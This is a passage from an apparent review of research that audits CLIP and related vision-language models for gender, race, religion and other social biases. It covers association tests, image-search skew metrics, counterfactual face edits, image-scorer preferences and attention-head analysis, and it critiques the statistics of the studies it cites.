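In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined nine models, eight from OpenAI and one from OpenCLIP. Their first test used standardised photographs of ten White women, each showing several emotions in a black shirt and again in a black bra. The team compared prompts that named the emotion, such as "angry woman", with otherwise identical prompts that did not. Each set had 30 prompts, made by putting six phrases into five templates. A positive effect means the emotion words fitted the shirt photographs better than the bra photographs.

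A second test used 20 pictures of women and 20 of men from Google searches such as "female CEO" and "male CEO". It compared how close the pictures were to phrases such as "person to have sex with" and to job titles. Here a positive effect means the pictures of women were closer to the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, than the pictures of men were. The table shows four of the nine models, with results for the more visible expressions of emotion.

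| Test | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI ViT-B/16 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.09 | 1.26 | 0.26 | 1.37 |
| Sadness | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
| Happiness | 0.22 | 0.68 | −1.08 | 1.26 |
| Sex vs science | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| Sex vs medicine | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Sex vs business | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The anger and business effects were positive in all nine models. The happiness effect was inconsistent, and the science effect was statistically significant in only three models.

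Both tests leave room for other explanations. The photographs of emotions include no men, so they cannot show whether a man without a shirt would produce the same effect. The score for "sex vs business" combines two comparisons, so it could be high because pictures of women lie unusually close to the sexual phrases or because pictures of men lie closer to "executive". Either would be a stereotyped association, but only the first would be evidence of sexualisation. The average similarities for each set of prompts would distinguish these two cases.

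### Religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation

Most association tests cover gender and race. In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) built a dataset, MMBias, for other groups. It has 3,500 pictures from Flickr, 250 for each of 14 groups, and 350 English phrases. They tested the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP by comparing the pictures with positive and negative words, then ran text-only and picture-only versions of the test. In this table, a positive value means the first group was closer to the negative material.

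| Groups compared | Pictures and words | Text only | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim vs Christian | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Jewish vs Christian | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Arab vs American | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Mexican vs American | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| Chinese vs American | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Mental disability vs no disability | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Physical disability vs no disability | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
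| LGBTQ vs heterosexual | 1.67 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

The words closest to each group follow familiar prejudices. They include "terrorist" for Muslims and Arabs, and "undocumented" for Mexicans.

These are some of the largest effects in the literature, but the pictures may account for part of them. A plain portrait doesn't show religion or sexual orientation, so a Flickr search returns pictures that signal them in some way. The words closest to the pictures of heterosexual people were "love" and "loved", which would suit photographs of couples. "Misery" and "troubled" were among the closest to the pictures of people with mental disabilities, and would suit staged pictures of distress. Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that their pictures contain many stereotypes and do not represent the groups. The test therefore measures how CLIP responds to Flickr users' portrayals of these groups. This is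 relevant to a product that handles such pictures, but it is weaker evidence of how CLIP would treat an ordinary photograph of a Muslim or gay person.

The same difficulty affects a regional audit that reused the design of the Google searches for "man" and "woman". In *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) compared pictures from nine regions with five positive words, including "trustworthy", and five negative ones, including "criminal". "Terrorist" was most similar to pictures of women from South-East Asia and from West Asia and North Africa. The authors link this to headscarves, and give the example of a picture of two women in which CLIP, asked "Who is the terrorist?", focused on the one wearing a hijab.

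The raw differences were small. The largest gap between negative and positive words, for men from West Asia and North Africa, averaged 0.016 per word. The paper also reports that differences between men and women on these words were larger in regions with less gender equality, with a correlation of −0.62 and a *p*-value of 0.007. With only nine regions, a correlation that strong should give a *p*-value of about 0.07, so this result could well be due to chance. The equivalent correlation for adjectives, −0.84, is stronger evidence.

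### How stable are the scores?

These results all come from models released in 2022 or earlier, and scores vary widely even among them. For example, the measured link between anger and clothing is small in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but large in ViT-B/32.

The choice of words also matters. Wolfe and Caliskan accept that changing a prompt will sometimes change the result. Averaging over several templates, as in the objectification study, reduces the influence of phrases such as "a photo of a", but not of the words being compared, such as "person to kiss" or "executive". Tests can also combine the words in different ways. The text of *Multi-Modal Bias* describes an average over each set, but its printed formula uses only the best-matching word, which would let a single word such as "terrorist" determine a picture's score.

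Text-only and picture-only tests can also give opposite results for the same model, in which case no single number describes its bias on that topic. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) tested whether CLIP associates men with science and women with the arts. The text version gave a large, significant negative effect, contrary to the stereotype, while the picture version gave a small, non-significant positive effect. In MMBias, Mexicans were more closely associated than Arabs with negative material in the text-only test (0.24), but less closely in the picture-only test (−0.92).

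Probe images add another source of variation. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP rates faces more positively the more they smile. If the women in a set of web pictures smile more than the men, a test of pleasantness will partly measure smiling. Everyone in the Chicago photographs has a neutral expression, which avoids this problem but makes the photographs unlike most pictures that a product handles.

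A low score does not prove that a model is fair. Janghorbani and de Melo reduced CLIP's Muslim-Christian effect from 1.72 to 0.57 by removing 54 dimensions from each embedding. They chose the dimensions whose removal lowered this score the most, so the drop was to be expected. Testing with different words and pictures would be a better check.

### The case for association tests

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan checked the SC-EAT against OASIS, a collection of 900 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. The test's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.77, which is good evidence that it can distinguish a picture of war from a picture of a family. But differences between two neutral portraits are much smaller, and the check does not show that the test measures those equally well.

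Wolfe, Yang and colleagues argue that the tests have direct practical meaning because CLIP labels pictures by cosine similarity. This is a strong argument for measuring similarities between pictures and words, but it supports the raw differences more than the effect sizes, which discard the scale that determines a label's probability. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that association scores correlate with bias in search results, which is some evidence of a link to real tasks.

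Testing many models is the best way to address doubts about stability. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found human-like biases in first impressions of faces across 43 CLIP models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) tested 131 models with new, more controlled words and pictures. It is close to a replication on newer encoders, but its scores cannot be compared directly with the older ones because the materials differ.

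*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) extended the method to video, using CLIP to embed clips from OpenAI's generator. An association in CLIP could therefore be mistaken for one in Sora. Human annotators also judged the clips, and their judgments matched the direction of the CLIP results for the occupations and awards with significant biases.

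## Tests of image search, and what skewed results do to viewers

A search test measures what a user would see. The auditor writes a neutral query, such as "a photo of a doctor", which mentions no group and fits members of every group. The auditor then counts how many of the top results show each group, as in the word-by-word audits of FairFace. Those audits ranked pictures of faces, but most search tests use whole scenes, where clothes, tools and other people can also affect the ranking.

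Some auditors build their queries from a template, as in the doctor example. Others remove the gendered words from captions that people wrote for real photographs. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) does this for 1,000 pictures from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr.

### Measuring the skew

The usual measures come from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised them for the tool that recruiters use to search for candidates on LinkedIn. For each group, they divide its share of the top *k* results by a reference share and take the natural logarithm. MaxSkew@k is the largest value over all groups:

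$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{a}\ \ln\frac{p_{a,k}}{q_a}$$

Here *p<sub>a,k</sub>* is group *a*'s share of the top *k* results and *q<sub>a</sub>* is its reference share, which in most of these tests is its share of the collection. A value of zero means every group has exactly its reference share.

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show men and half show women, and 70 of the first 100 results for "a photo of a doctor" show men. The skew for men is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, and the skew for women is ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51. MaxSkew@100 is the larger of the two, 0.34, so men appear 1.4 times as often in the results as in the collection. If all 100 results showed men, MaxSkew@100 would be ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two equal groups.

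With more groups, MaxSkew can be low even when one group is excluded. If a collection has seven racial groups of equal size, and the results leave out one group and represent the other six equally, MaxSkew is only ln(7/6), or about 0.15. Geyik and colleagues also define MinSkew@k, the smallest skew value over all groups, which would reveal the exclusion.

Published figures need careful reading because definitions vary. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* uses the largest absolute value, which gives 0.51 instead of 0.34 in the doctor example. The original paper also mistakenly gives the natural logarithm of 0.5 as about −0.3, which is the base-10 value. The correct value is about −0.69.

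The choice of *k* matters too, because a ranking can be nearly even over 1,000 results and still fill the first screen with men. Geyik and colleagues suggest matching *k* to the number of results users see, such as 25 for a search engine that shows 25 per page. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) uses the first 1,000 results, averaged over five gender-balanced samples of pictures.

NDKL, short for normalised discounted cumulative Kullback-Leibler divergence, covers the whole ranking. At each position *i*, the auditor calculates how far the mix of groups up to that point, *D<sub>i</sub>*, departs from the reference mix *D*. Early positions get more weight:

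$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_a D_i(a)\ln\frac{D_i(a)}{D(a)}$$

*Z* is the sum of the weights. For a list of three men and one woman from a collection that is half men, MaxSkew@4 is 0.41 in any order, but NDKL is 0.47 if the woman comes third and 0.30 if she comes second. NDKL doesn't show which group benefits, and it is hard to interpret without a comparison. Even a list that alternates man, woman, man, woman scores 0.28, because the first result alone can't be balanced between men and women.

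### Is it the model or the collection?

In an early and much-cited paper, *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) made captions from COCO and Flickr30K gender-neutral and used them as search queries. For example, "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". They labelled a picture male if its original captions mentioned only men, female if they mentioned only women, and neutral otherwise. Their bias score is the number of male pictures minus the number of female ones, divided by their sum, so 0 means an even split and 1 means all male.

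On a COCO test set of 1,000 pictures, CLIP scored 0.26 for the first ten results, which works out at about 6.3 men and 3.7 women, although Wang and colleagues give 6.4 and 3.6. On Flickr30K it scored 0.36, or about 6.8 men in ten. SCAN, an older model trained separately on each dataset, scored 0.25 on COCO and 0.40 on Flickr30K, so the skew was not limited to models trained on web pictures.

These numbers alone don't show that CLIP prefers pictures of men, because the collection may have contained more of them. *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) used gender labels for COCO that mark 7,771 pictures as male and 3,152 as female. If the 2021 test set had a similar mix, picking pictures at random would have returned about seven men in ten, more than CLIP did. The comparison is rough, since a query whose results show no men or women counts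 as zero and pulls the average down, but it still makes the 6.4 figure weak evidence of a preference in the model.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They took Google image results for a range of occupations and measured the average similarity between each occupation's name and its pictures of men, then did the same for its pictures of women. These averages do not depend on how many pictures each group has. The absolute gap between them averaged 0.011 across occupations, about half the gap in the earlier nurse example. Telemarketer, chemist and housekeeper had some of the larger gaps.

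Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, explicitly distinguished bias in the model from imbalance in the image collection. In one test they removed the dimensions of CLIP's embeddings most closely tied to gender. For the query "engineer", a picture's similarity score then had almost no relation to gender, but the top results still showed mostly men because most of the pictures in the collection were of men.

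They also compared CLIP with random selection on two collections of Google image results for occupations. Their score is the absolute difference between the numbers of pictures from two groups in the top 100 results, divided by the number of results.

| Collection | Attribute | Random selection | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 occupations | Gender | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 96 occupations | Gender | 0.32 | 0.36 |
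| 96 occupations | Skin tone | 0.42 | 0.50 |

In the larger collection, CLIP added 0.04 to the gender imbalance and 0.08 to the skin-tone imbalance, so most of the skew existed before the model ranked anything. The first row is harder to trust because a random baseline as high as 0.64 doesn't fit Kong and colleagues' description of that collection as having only a modest majority of men.

Testing on a balanced image collection measures how much the model itself skews results, but only a test on the product's own collection shows what users will see. A company that tests only on a balanced collection could approve a model and still launch a search page that returns mostly men for "engineer".

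### The same models on different collections

To vary the gender balance, Lazzaro and colleagues built collections of 3,000 labelled COCO pictures in which 30%, 50% or 70% showed men. They ran 500 captions as queries, half belonging to pictures of men and half to pictures of women, and repeated the sampling three times.

Most of the captions used as queries here mention gender, so the researchers could measure two things that they couldn't with neutral queries. Accuracy is how often the caption's own picture appears in the top results. The match rate is the share of the top results that show the same gender as that picture. The table gives the gaps between queries about men and queries about women, in percentage points, for the top five results.

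| Collection | Match-rate gap, CLIP | Match-rate gap, BLIP-2 | Accuracy gap, CLIP | Accuracy gap, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% men | 23.6 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% men | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 70% men | 15.1 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 9.9 |

CLIP here is the ViT-B/16 version. The balanced collection isolates the model's own contribution to the match-rate gap, which was small for both models. The gaps in the other two collections favoured whichever gender was in the majority, largely because of the collections' gender mix. If 70% of a collection shows women, random results match a query about a woman 70% of the time and a query about a man 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points. CLIP's gap was smaller than that because the model made some use of the gender in the caption.

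Accuracy moved in the other direction, with both models finding the right picture more often for women when men made up 70% of the collection. Lazzaro and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' tendency to do better on queries about women and partly to there being fewer similar pictures competing with each picture of a woman. An unbalanced collection can give the minority fewer places in the results but better accuracy, so reporting only one of these measures can mislead.

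The skin-tone test used three collections of 975 pictures, with captions that did not systematically mention skin tone. CLIP was more accurate for light-skinned people in all three. The gap was 7.2 points in the balanced collection, 3.9 when 30% of the pictures showed dark-skinned people, and 7.6 when 70% did. Unequal numbers of light- and dark-skinned people can't explain the gap in the balanced collection. An audit that only counted how often each group appeared in the results of neutral queries would miss this performance disparity.

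Higher accuracy did not always mean more even results. In the balanced gender test, BLIP-2 had the right picture in its top five for 81% of queries and CLIP for 53%, but their accuracy gaps were about the same. A version of CLIP adjusted to reduce gender bias had a match-rate gap of 10.6 points, almost three times the original's. The study also shows that someone can push a collection's search results towards one group by adding manipulated pictures to it.

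### Balanced pictures of people at work

Another way to remove the influence of the image collection is to build a balanced collection for each occupation. *VisoGender* (Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) contains 690 pictures covering 23 occupations. Its search test uses the pictures that show two people, such as a doctor with a patient. Each occupation has 20 of these, and the professional looks masculine to the annotators in half of them. The query uses a neutral pronoun, as in "the doctor and their patient".

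Their bias score, Bias@10, is the number of masculine-looking professionals in the top ten minus the number of feminine-looking ones, divided by ten. The table gives averages over the 23 occupations for six contrastive models.

| Model | Bias@10 | MaxSkew@10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| SLIP | 0.00 | 0.17 |
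| DeCLIP | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| FILIP | 0.03 | 0.17 |

CLIP's score corresponds to about 5.8 men in the top ten, and 15 of the 23 occupations leaned towards men. Hall and colleagues conclude that all the models mainly favour men, but given how much the scores vary between occupations, those of SLIP, FILIP and the LAION-2B model could easily be due to chance. CLIP's average is more than three standard errors from zero. When the researchers put the other person first in the query, CLIP's score fell to 0.10 and SLIP's became slightly negative.

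The MaxSkew scores make the models look more biased than they are. SLIP scores 0.17 even though its average Bias@10 is zero, because a lean towards women in one occupation and a lean towards men in another cancel out in Bias@10 but add up in MaxSkew. More importantly, shuffling 20 pictures at random and taking the first ten would give a MaxSkew of about 0.15 on average, so nearly all of each model's score is what chance would produce with so few pictures. Any audit that uses short lists will face this sampling error.

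VisoGender also includes a pronoun test, in which the model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". On pictures of two people, CLIP was right 27 percentage points more often when the professional was a woman. The same model still ranked men higher for neutral queries, so a test of accuracy can't replace a test of search results.

Balancing the pictures limits which jobs a test can cover. VisoGender left out plumbers, for example, because the team could not find five usable pictures of a feminine-looking plumber with a masculine-looking client. The jobs with the most lopsided pictures online are the hardest to include, and they may also be the ones where a model's associations are strongest. The VisoGender results could therefore understate the skew for jobs in general.

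### Do association scores predict search results?

If association scores predicted search results, an auditor could learn about a search product from the embeddings alone. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* is the most systematic test of whether they do. It covers three models (OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2) and six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women.

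The pictures of people came from the Chicago Face Database. The researchers used an image generator to blend pairs of faces within each group, then sampled 1,000 blended faces per group. For the text, they took about 20,000 English words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is) and put each into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy."

One experiment worked as follows:

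1. For each face, the researchers calculated an SC-EAT score from its similarity to the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant words.
2. They used the same face as a query and retrieved the 500 best-matching sentences out of the full list.
3. They averaged the human valence ratings of the words in those sentences.
4. Across the 1,000 faces of a group, they correlated the SC-EAT scores with these averages, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values.

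A high correlation means that faces closer to pleasant words in the embeddings also retrieve more pleasant words. Other experiments searched from text to pictures, or measured the share of results from each group. Baseline tests checked, for example, whether a pleasant picture retrieves pleasant words. The study took its pictures without a group label from OASIS, a set of pictures rated for pleasantness.

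| Experiment | Picture as query | Text as query |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: pleasant or unpleasant queries, pleasantness of results | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Baseline: queries about a group, share of results from that group | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Bias: queries about a group, pleasantness of results | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Bias: pleasant or unpleasant queries, share of results from each group | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The study reports 114 correlations, with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Baseline tests, which measure whether the model handles pleasantness and group labels sensibly, account for 42 of them, and the other 72 concern bias. The last row with text as the query is the closest to an ordinary image search. In that test, a word such as "happy" ranks 6,000 faces, and the researchers count the groups in the top 500. The average correlation was 0.78, a little below the overall mean but still high.

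Some correlation between the SC-EAT score and the search ranking is built in, because both are computed from the same cosine similarities. In the experiment above, the list that the search ranks even includes the 50 words used to compute the SC-EAT score. If a face lies close to "poison" and "jail" in the embeddings, a search that ranks words by closeness to that face will tend to return such words.

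The paper accepts that the link may seem intuitive because both measures share an embedding space, but argues that it is "not trivial", since its strength differs widely between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved OASIS pictures for phrases about a group, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men.

That answer shows that association scores predict search results better for some groups than for others, but not that the high average is more than the shared similarities would produce. A more demanding test would calculate the association scores with one set of words and pictures and run the searches with another. The text-to-picture test with OASIS is also coarse, because the top 500 results make up more than half of the 900 pictures.

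Each correlation also covers only one group, so it doesn't compare groups with each other. A value of 0.8 for Black women means that, among pictures or phrases about Black women, those with more negative scores tend to retrieve more negative results. The SC-EAT scores themselves are the evidence that the models treat groups differently. On a standardised scale, Black women (−1.43) and Black men (−1.31) had the most negative associations, White men (0.44) and White women (0.45) were in between, and Asian women (1.21) had the most positive.

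Two of the study's wider conclusions rest on less evidence. The study reports that bias carries over more strongly in larger models, but for CLIP it compares only two models, which also divide pictures into patches of different sizes. It also suggests that the link is weaker for groups that appear less often in the training data. The evidence for this is how often phrases such as "Black women" occur in Google's collection of digitised books, which is a poor guide to captions on the web.

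The result is most useful to an auditor when a product ranks pictures by plain cosine similarity. A strong association is then a good reason to expect skewed results, although running the searches is about as easy and shows directly whether the results are skewed. Extending the finding to systems that process the embeddings further would be unwise, and studies of captioning have found a much weaker link.

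### What viewers take from skewed results

Skewed search results matter more if they change what people believe. Researchers have tested whether they do, using image search in general rather than services known to run on CLIP. Their findings suggest how skewed results from any model might affect viewers.

Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson published the best-known early study in 2015, six years before CLIP. They collected the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations and had crowd workers label the gender of the people shown. Kong and colleagues later used this collection and a larger one to test CLIP. In an experiment, image results shifted people's estimates of how many men and women work in an occupation by about 7%, according to *Representativeness and face-ism*. This is a modest effect. People also learn about common jobs in other ways, such as by meeting doctors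 and teachers, which probably limits the influence of one page of pictures.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) found that gender bias in a widely used search engine's output correlates with the degree of gender inequality in the society concerned. They then showed people the patterns of bias they had found, which led participants to think and act in ways that reinforce inequality. They suggest a cycle in which social inequality biases search results and the biased results reinforce the inequality. The experiment supports the claim that results influence viewers, but the claim that society influences results rests on the correlation, which could arise from the pictures available online, what users click on, or the ranking algorithm itself.

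Pictures may also have a stronger effect than text. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) conclude that the growth of images online significantly worsens gender bias. In their experiment, people who looked up occupations through Google's image results came away with more gender-biased beliefs than people who looked up written descriptions. This matters for products that replace text with pictures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. Pictures nearly always reveal a person's apparent gender, whereas a written description of a job can leave it out, so even a balanced page of pictures would draw more attention to gender than text does.

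None of these experiments measures how much a MaxSkew of 0.34 would change viewers' beliefs. To measure that, researchers would have to show people results with several known degrees of skew, preferably more than once, since users see many such pages over the years. User complaints are a poor substitute for an audit. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice gender bias in image results.

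## Experiments that change one thing in the picture or the model

Photographs of two groups differ in more than the people they show. In a set of pictures of doctors, more of the men may wear white coats and more of the women scrubs, and the backgrounds, poses and lighting may differ too. If CLIP gives the men higher scores for "doctor", the cause could be the faces or the coats. Collecting more photographs doesn't solve this, because the new ones will usually contain the same differences.

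Some researchers change only the apparent race or gender of the person in a picture and keep the rest of the picture the same. Others use the same pictures and change part of the model, so any change in the output must come from that part.

### Counterfactual images

Counterfactual images differ in one attribute of the person shown and are otherwise as alike as possible. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* used CausalFace, a set of computer-generated faces that vary in race, gender and age independently of pose, expression and lighting. The researchers compared CLIP's responses to these faces with its responses to ordinary photographs. Two other sets, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, show matched people in different jobs and settings.

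Generated pictures may look unlike the photographs that a product handles, and the generator may add details that nobody asked for, such as earrings on the female version. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (January 2026) tried to combine realism with control by editing real photographs. They started with 48, eight each of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. A Google image editor then produced ten versions of each, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups, for a total of 480 pictures. It was instructed to keep the clothes, pose, background, expression and apparent age the same.

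Pixels changed about six times as much inside the face as outside it, and GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample. However, about 12% of the edited pictures had a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph.

The team tested five chat models that accept pictures, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not CLIP itself. In one task, they showed each model two versions of a photograph and asked which person seemed likely to earn more. Each model chose the favoured group in a pairing between 88% and 93% of the time on average. The models tended to favour men and often ranked Black women last. When asked whom the user would feel more comfortable asking for directions, the models tended to favour women, and they chose the favoured group less often, 68% to 79% of the time.

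This result is weaker evidence of bias because the model was instructed to approximate how people might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflected stereotypes. A model that could describe the stereotypes without otherwise relying on them could have given the same answers.

A more realistic task gave the model a job title, a short biography and a portrait, and asked it to recommend a salary. With 50 biographies for each job, there were 24,000 combinations. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing only the face can shift the recommended salary. The evidence is strong for Llama 3.2, whose recommendations differed by race across all jobs combined (*p* < 0.001). The equivalent *p*-values were 0.055 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for Gemini, and no model showed a significant overall gender effect. Effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out, since Gemini's recommendations differed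 by race for cooks, nurses and teachers.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much Gemini's salary estimates for each racial group differed from its overall estimates. The difference for Black people was about five times as large on an earlier set of uncontrolled photographs as on the edited ones, and for Middle Eastern people it was about 12 times as large. For education estimates, the differences for both groups were smaller on the uncontrolled photographs. The two sets show different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clothing and setting can hide a difference as well as create one.

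The choice of image editor also affects the results. Chen and colleagues remade a quarter of the pictures with an OpenAI editor and found broadly similar patterns, but the direction of Gemini's gender gap matched across editors in only half of the jobs compared, no better than chance. The method would work equally well on CLIP, since an auditor could compute the similarity of each of the ten versions to "a photo of a doctor".

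### Do image scorers prefer some groups?

The results on aesthetic and preference scorers are the hardest to reconcile. An aesthetic scorer predicts how attractive people will find a picture, and a preference scorer predicts which of several generated pictures they will choose. Developers use both to filter training data, pick the best of several generated pictures, or steer an image generator, in which case the scorer is also called a reward model. LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and HPS are built on CLIP, while ImageReward is built on BLIP.

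*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such scorers on matched pictures from CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". This looks like a general preference for certain pictures rather than a stereotyped association, because the ranking hardly depends on the words. By contrast, VQAScore, which uses another model to check whether a picture matches a text, ranked White people highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones.

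Occupations produced the largest gender differences. For a given job, the scorers tended to give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of its workers in the United States. The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and workplaces also indicate the job.

The researchers then used the scorers to steer three image generators. They started with pictures of people from specific groups and used prompts that named no group, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then repeatedly adjusted the generator's random starting point to raise the score. With HPS, 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people came to look White, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP's own score.

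The pictures might also change race because any adjustment pushes a generator back towards its default doctor, who may be White. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this by lowering the score instead of raising it. The pictures then kept their original race more often, which suggests that the scorers cause the change. However, the researchers judged race by comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with those of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, so CLIP's own associations could affect the count.

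In a separate test with prompts that named a gender, steering with PickScore raised the share of pictures a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (August 2026), Xu made the skin in each picture lighter or darker in small steps and left everything else unchanged, rather than comparing people from different groups. The study covered 210 real faces from FairFace and 54 pictures from the image generator SDXL, each in seven versions.

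Xu's asymmetry measure is negative if a scorer gives higher scores to the darker versions and positive if it gives higher scores to the lighter ones. The scorers use different scales, so the asymmetries are comparable only within a row. The last two columns show how much skin lightness changes, in degrees on a standard scale, when the highest-scoring of four versions is chosen instead of a random one. Negative values mean darker skin.

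| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Shift, synthetic | Shift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

LAION-Aesthetics strongly favored darker skin on synthetic faces. On real faces, the asymmetry reversed and was about 6.5 times smaller, and the shift in selected skin tone was no longer significant. LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore mainly scored the unaltered pictures of real faces above both the lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores by about the same amount, so the penalty wasn't specific to skin. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity, which fits a separate audit of the scorer on large image collections. But PickScore gave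 higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, so the term doesn't fit every change.

Xu attributes the large synthetic effect to the way SDXL renders skin, but the experiment doesn't identify which feature of the rendering is responsible. The 54 synthetic pictures also come from only nine combinations of scene and random seed, each repeated with six skin tones, so they vary less than 54 unrelated pictures would.

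These results do not refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, as Xu points out. Darkening a White person's skin doesn't turn the picture into one of a Black person, because hair, facial features and other cues stay the same. Xu also used only one prompt, "a photo", which can't reveal an association with a job or a character trait. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered classifying their pictures by skin tone, but rejected the idea because lighting and shading distorted the estimates and because skin tone doesn't capture features such as hair texture.

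Xu's findings are still a reason to check the earlier rankings on real photographs. If an image generator draws White faces more convincingly, a scorer that rewards only good rendering will rank them highest. Running the scorers on the 480 edited photographs from the face-only study would be a useful test.

The product determines which of Xu's results matters more. A company that filters web photographs should pay more attention to the results for real faces. If a company uses a scorer to choose among SDXL pictures, its users will see synthetic faces, so a preference that appears only with those faces could still affect what they see.

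### Finding the components that carry gender

Changing the model can show where an association comes from. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, studied a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B. Its image encoder has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head gathers information from selected patches of the picture and adds a list of numbers to a running total that eventually becomes the embedding, so researchers can calculate what each of the 384 heads contributes.

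The team compared these contributions with the embeddings of words for occupations, genders and ages, and looked for heads that aligned strongly with one demographic group. They then replaced each suspected head's output with its average over all pictures. This removes what the head adds about a particular picture and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

They tested the result on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from FACET, a collection for fairness tests. The original model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors. Neutralising four heads changed the results for doctors as follows:

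| Model | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| One final-layer head neutralised | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four heads neutralised | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

The improvement for female doctors is large for such a small change, and most of it comes from one head. The effect across all occupations was modest. Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted labels do not depend on gender and 1 when the dependence is strongest, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%, but accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, because the mechanism by which the heads mislabelled female doctors had also helped the model label nurses correctly.

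Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left Cramér's V at 0.381 on average over ten attempts. This supports the finding, but the comparison favours the chosen heads because Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest bias on these same photographs. Choosing the heads on one set of photographs and testing them on another would be more convincing.

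Age was harder to locate. Neutralising three suspected heads only changed the measure for age from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. The figure for older guards did not improve, but there were only 29 of them. Age may be spread across more of the network, or the method may be worse at finding it. Yasser and colleagues present the technique as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

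### Subtracting a demographic direction

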